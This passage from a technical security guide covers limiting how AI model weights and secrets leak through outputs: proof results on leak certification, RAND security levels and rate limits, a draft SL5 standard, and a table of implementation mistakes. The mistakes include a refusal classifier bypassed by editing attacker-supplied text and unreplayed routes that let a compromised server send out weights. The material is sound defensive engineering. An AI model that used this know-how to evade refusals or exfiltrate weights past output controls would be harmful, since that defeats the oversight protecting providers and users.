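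Feng and Stiller also prove that a leaking prompt can be checked quickly once found, but certifying that *no* prompt leaks is co-NP-complete for general models with deterministic output. An efficient general method is therefore unlikely to exist. They found an efficient method for a restricted kind of model that processes short stretches of text and combines them in a single global step. With two global steps the problem is hard again in general, and commercial language models have many more.

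A provider could restrict the prompts instead of the model. A form with 12 yes-or-no choices allows 4,096 prompts, and a tester can run them all. The test should match how the real server runs, because Feng and Stiller found that in one of 48 cases, processing prompts in batches changed the verdict on whether a model leaked.

### What security standards ask of outputs

RAND, a US research organisation, set out five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Several of its recommendations correspond to clauses in the specification:

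| Level | Intended to stop | Measures for outputs |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Text in, tokens or logits out; a rate limit for each set of login credentials; monitoring added up across each user's sessions and across all users |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | A hardware limit on total output, such as 5% of the weights' size per year; small random changes to outputs |
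| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The same inference time for every request |

The SL3 interface is looser than the specification because it allows logits, the scores that Carlini and colleagues needed to recover a model's last layer. The report also gives 100 tokens per second as an example limit for one set of credentials. At that rate, one account would need about 15 years to receive as many bits as the imagined company's weights contain, but 25,000 accounts could do it in under six hours. The monitoring across all users therefore matters, but the report gives no threshold for it.

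The SL4 limit counts output on every connection together, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading the theft across many accounts or servers. But 5% of 800 billion bits allows only about 4.8 million full-length answers a year, and the imagined company sends 480 million. RAND also advises assuming that an attacker could shrink the weights at least tenfold, which would lower the limit to 480,000 answers. Some of its experts thought rate limits extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal use.

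The random changes at SL4 would conflict with the replay clause if the model server made them, so the gateway should make them after the replay, using random numbers that no attacker controls. The SL4 recommendations also include secure hardware that runs only approved code and outputs only the model's response. This serves the same purpose as the replay clause but relies on the hardware instead of a second computation.

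*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of detailed SL5 requirements. It lists outputs among the assets to protect, because others could use them to distil or reverse-engineer a model. Its main safeguard against theft is a physical limit on the data that leaves the machines holding the weights. The draft gives no figure for that limit and leaves each organisation to set it according to the model's size and the expected attackers.

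The draft also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs the organisation needs to send. If they aren't, the draft requires "alternative controls", which the rule on data theft doesn't specify. The assumption fails for the imagined company, whose yearly output can carry about five times as many bits as its weights. Even if the assumption held, a public API couldn't run inside the system Thiergart and colleagues describe, because they prohibit all connections to outside networks.

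Limits based on the size of the weights do little to protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that someone can pass on a valuable training method in a brief conversation. A 100-word description would fit within any of these limits, so a provider that wants to protect its methods has to name them as a separate secret.

### Common mistakes

Each of these mistakes can leave the written specification looking correct:

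| Mistake | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| An unlisted field | The browser's language setting reaches the model | The answer changes when only that setting changes |
| A check that reads attacker data | The classifier sees a company description that the customer wrote | Editing the description turns a refusal into an answer |
| Accounts counted separately | The limit applies to each access key | A customer with ten keys gets 100,000 answers a month |
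| Replay of only some outputs | Stored answers skip the trusted machine | The gateway sends more answers than the trusted machine has checked |

The third mistake can follow from good practice. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends a separate access token for each application, which makes it easier to limit what each one can do. The provider should still add up the answers from all of a customer's tokens.

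To find the fourth mistake, a developer can make the server return an altered answer on every route to the user, including stored answers, retries and error messages. The gateway should stop every altered answer. If one gets through, an attacker who controls the server could use that route to send out the weights without replay slowing them down.
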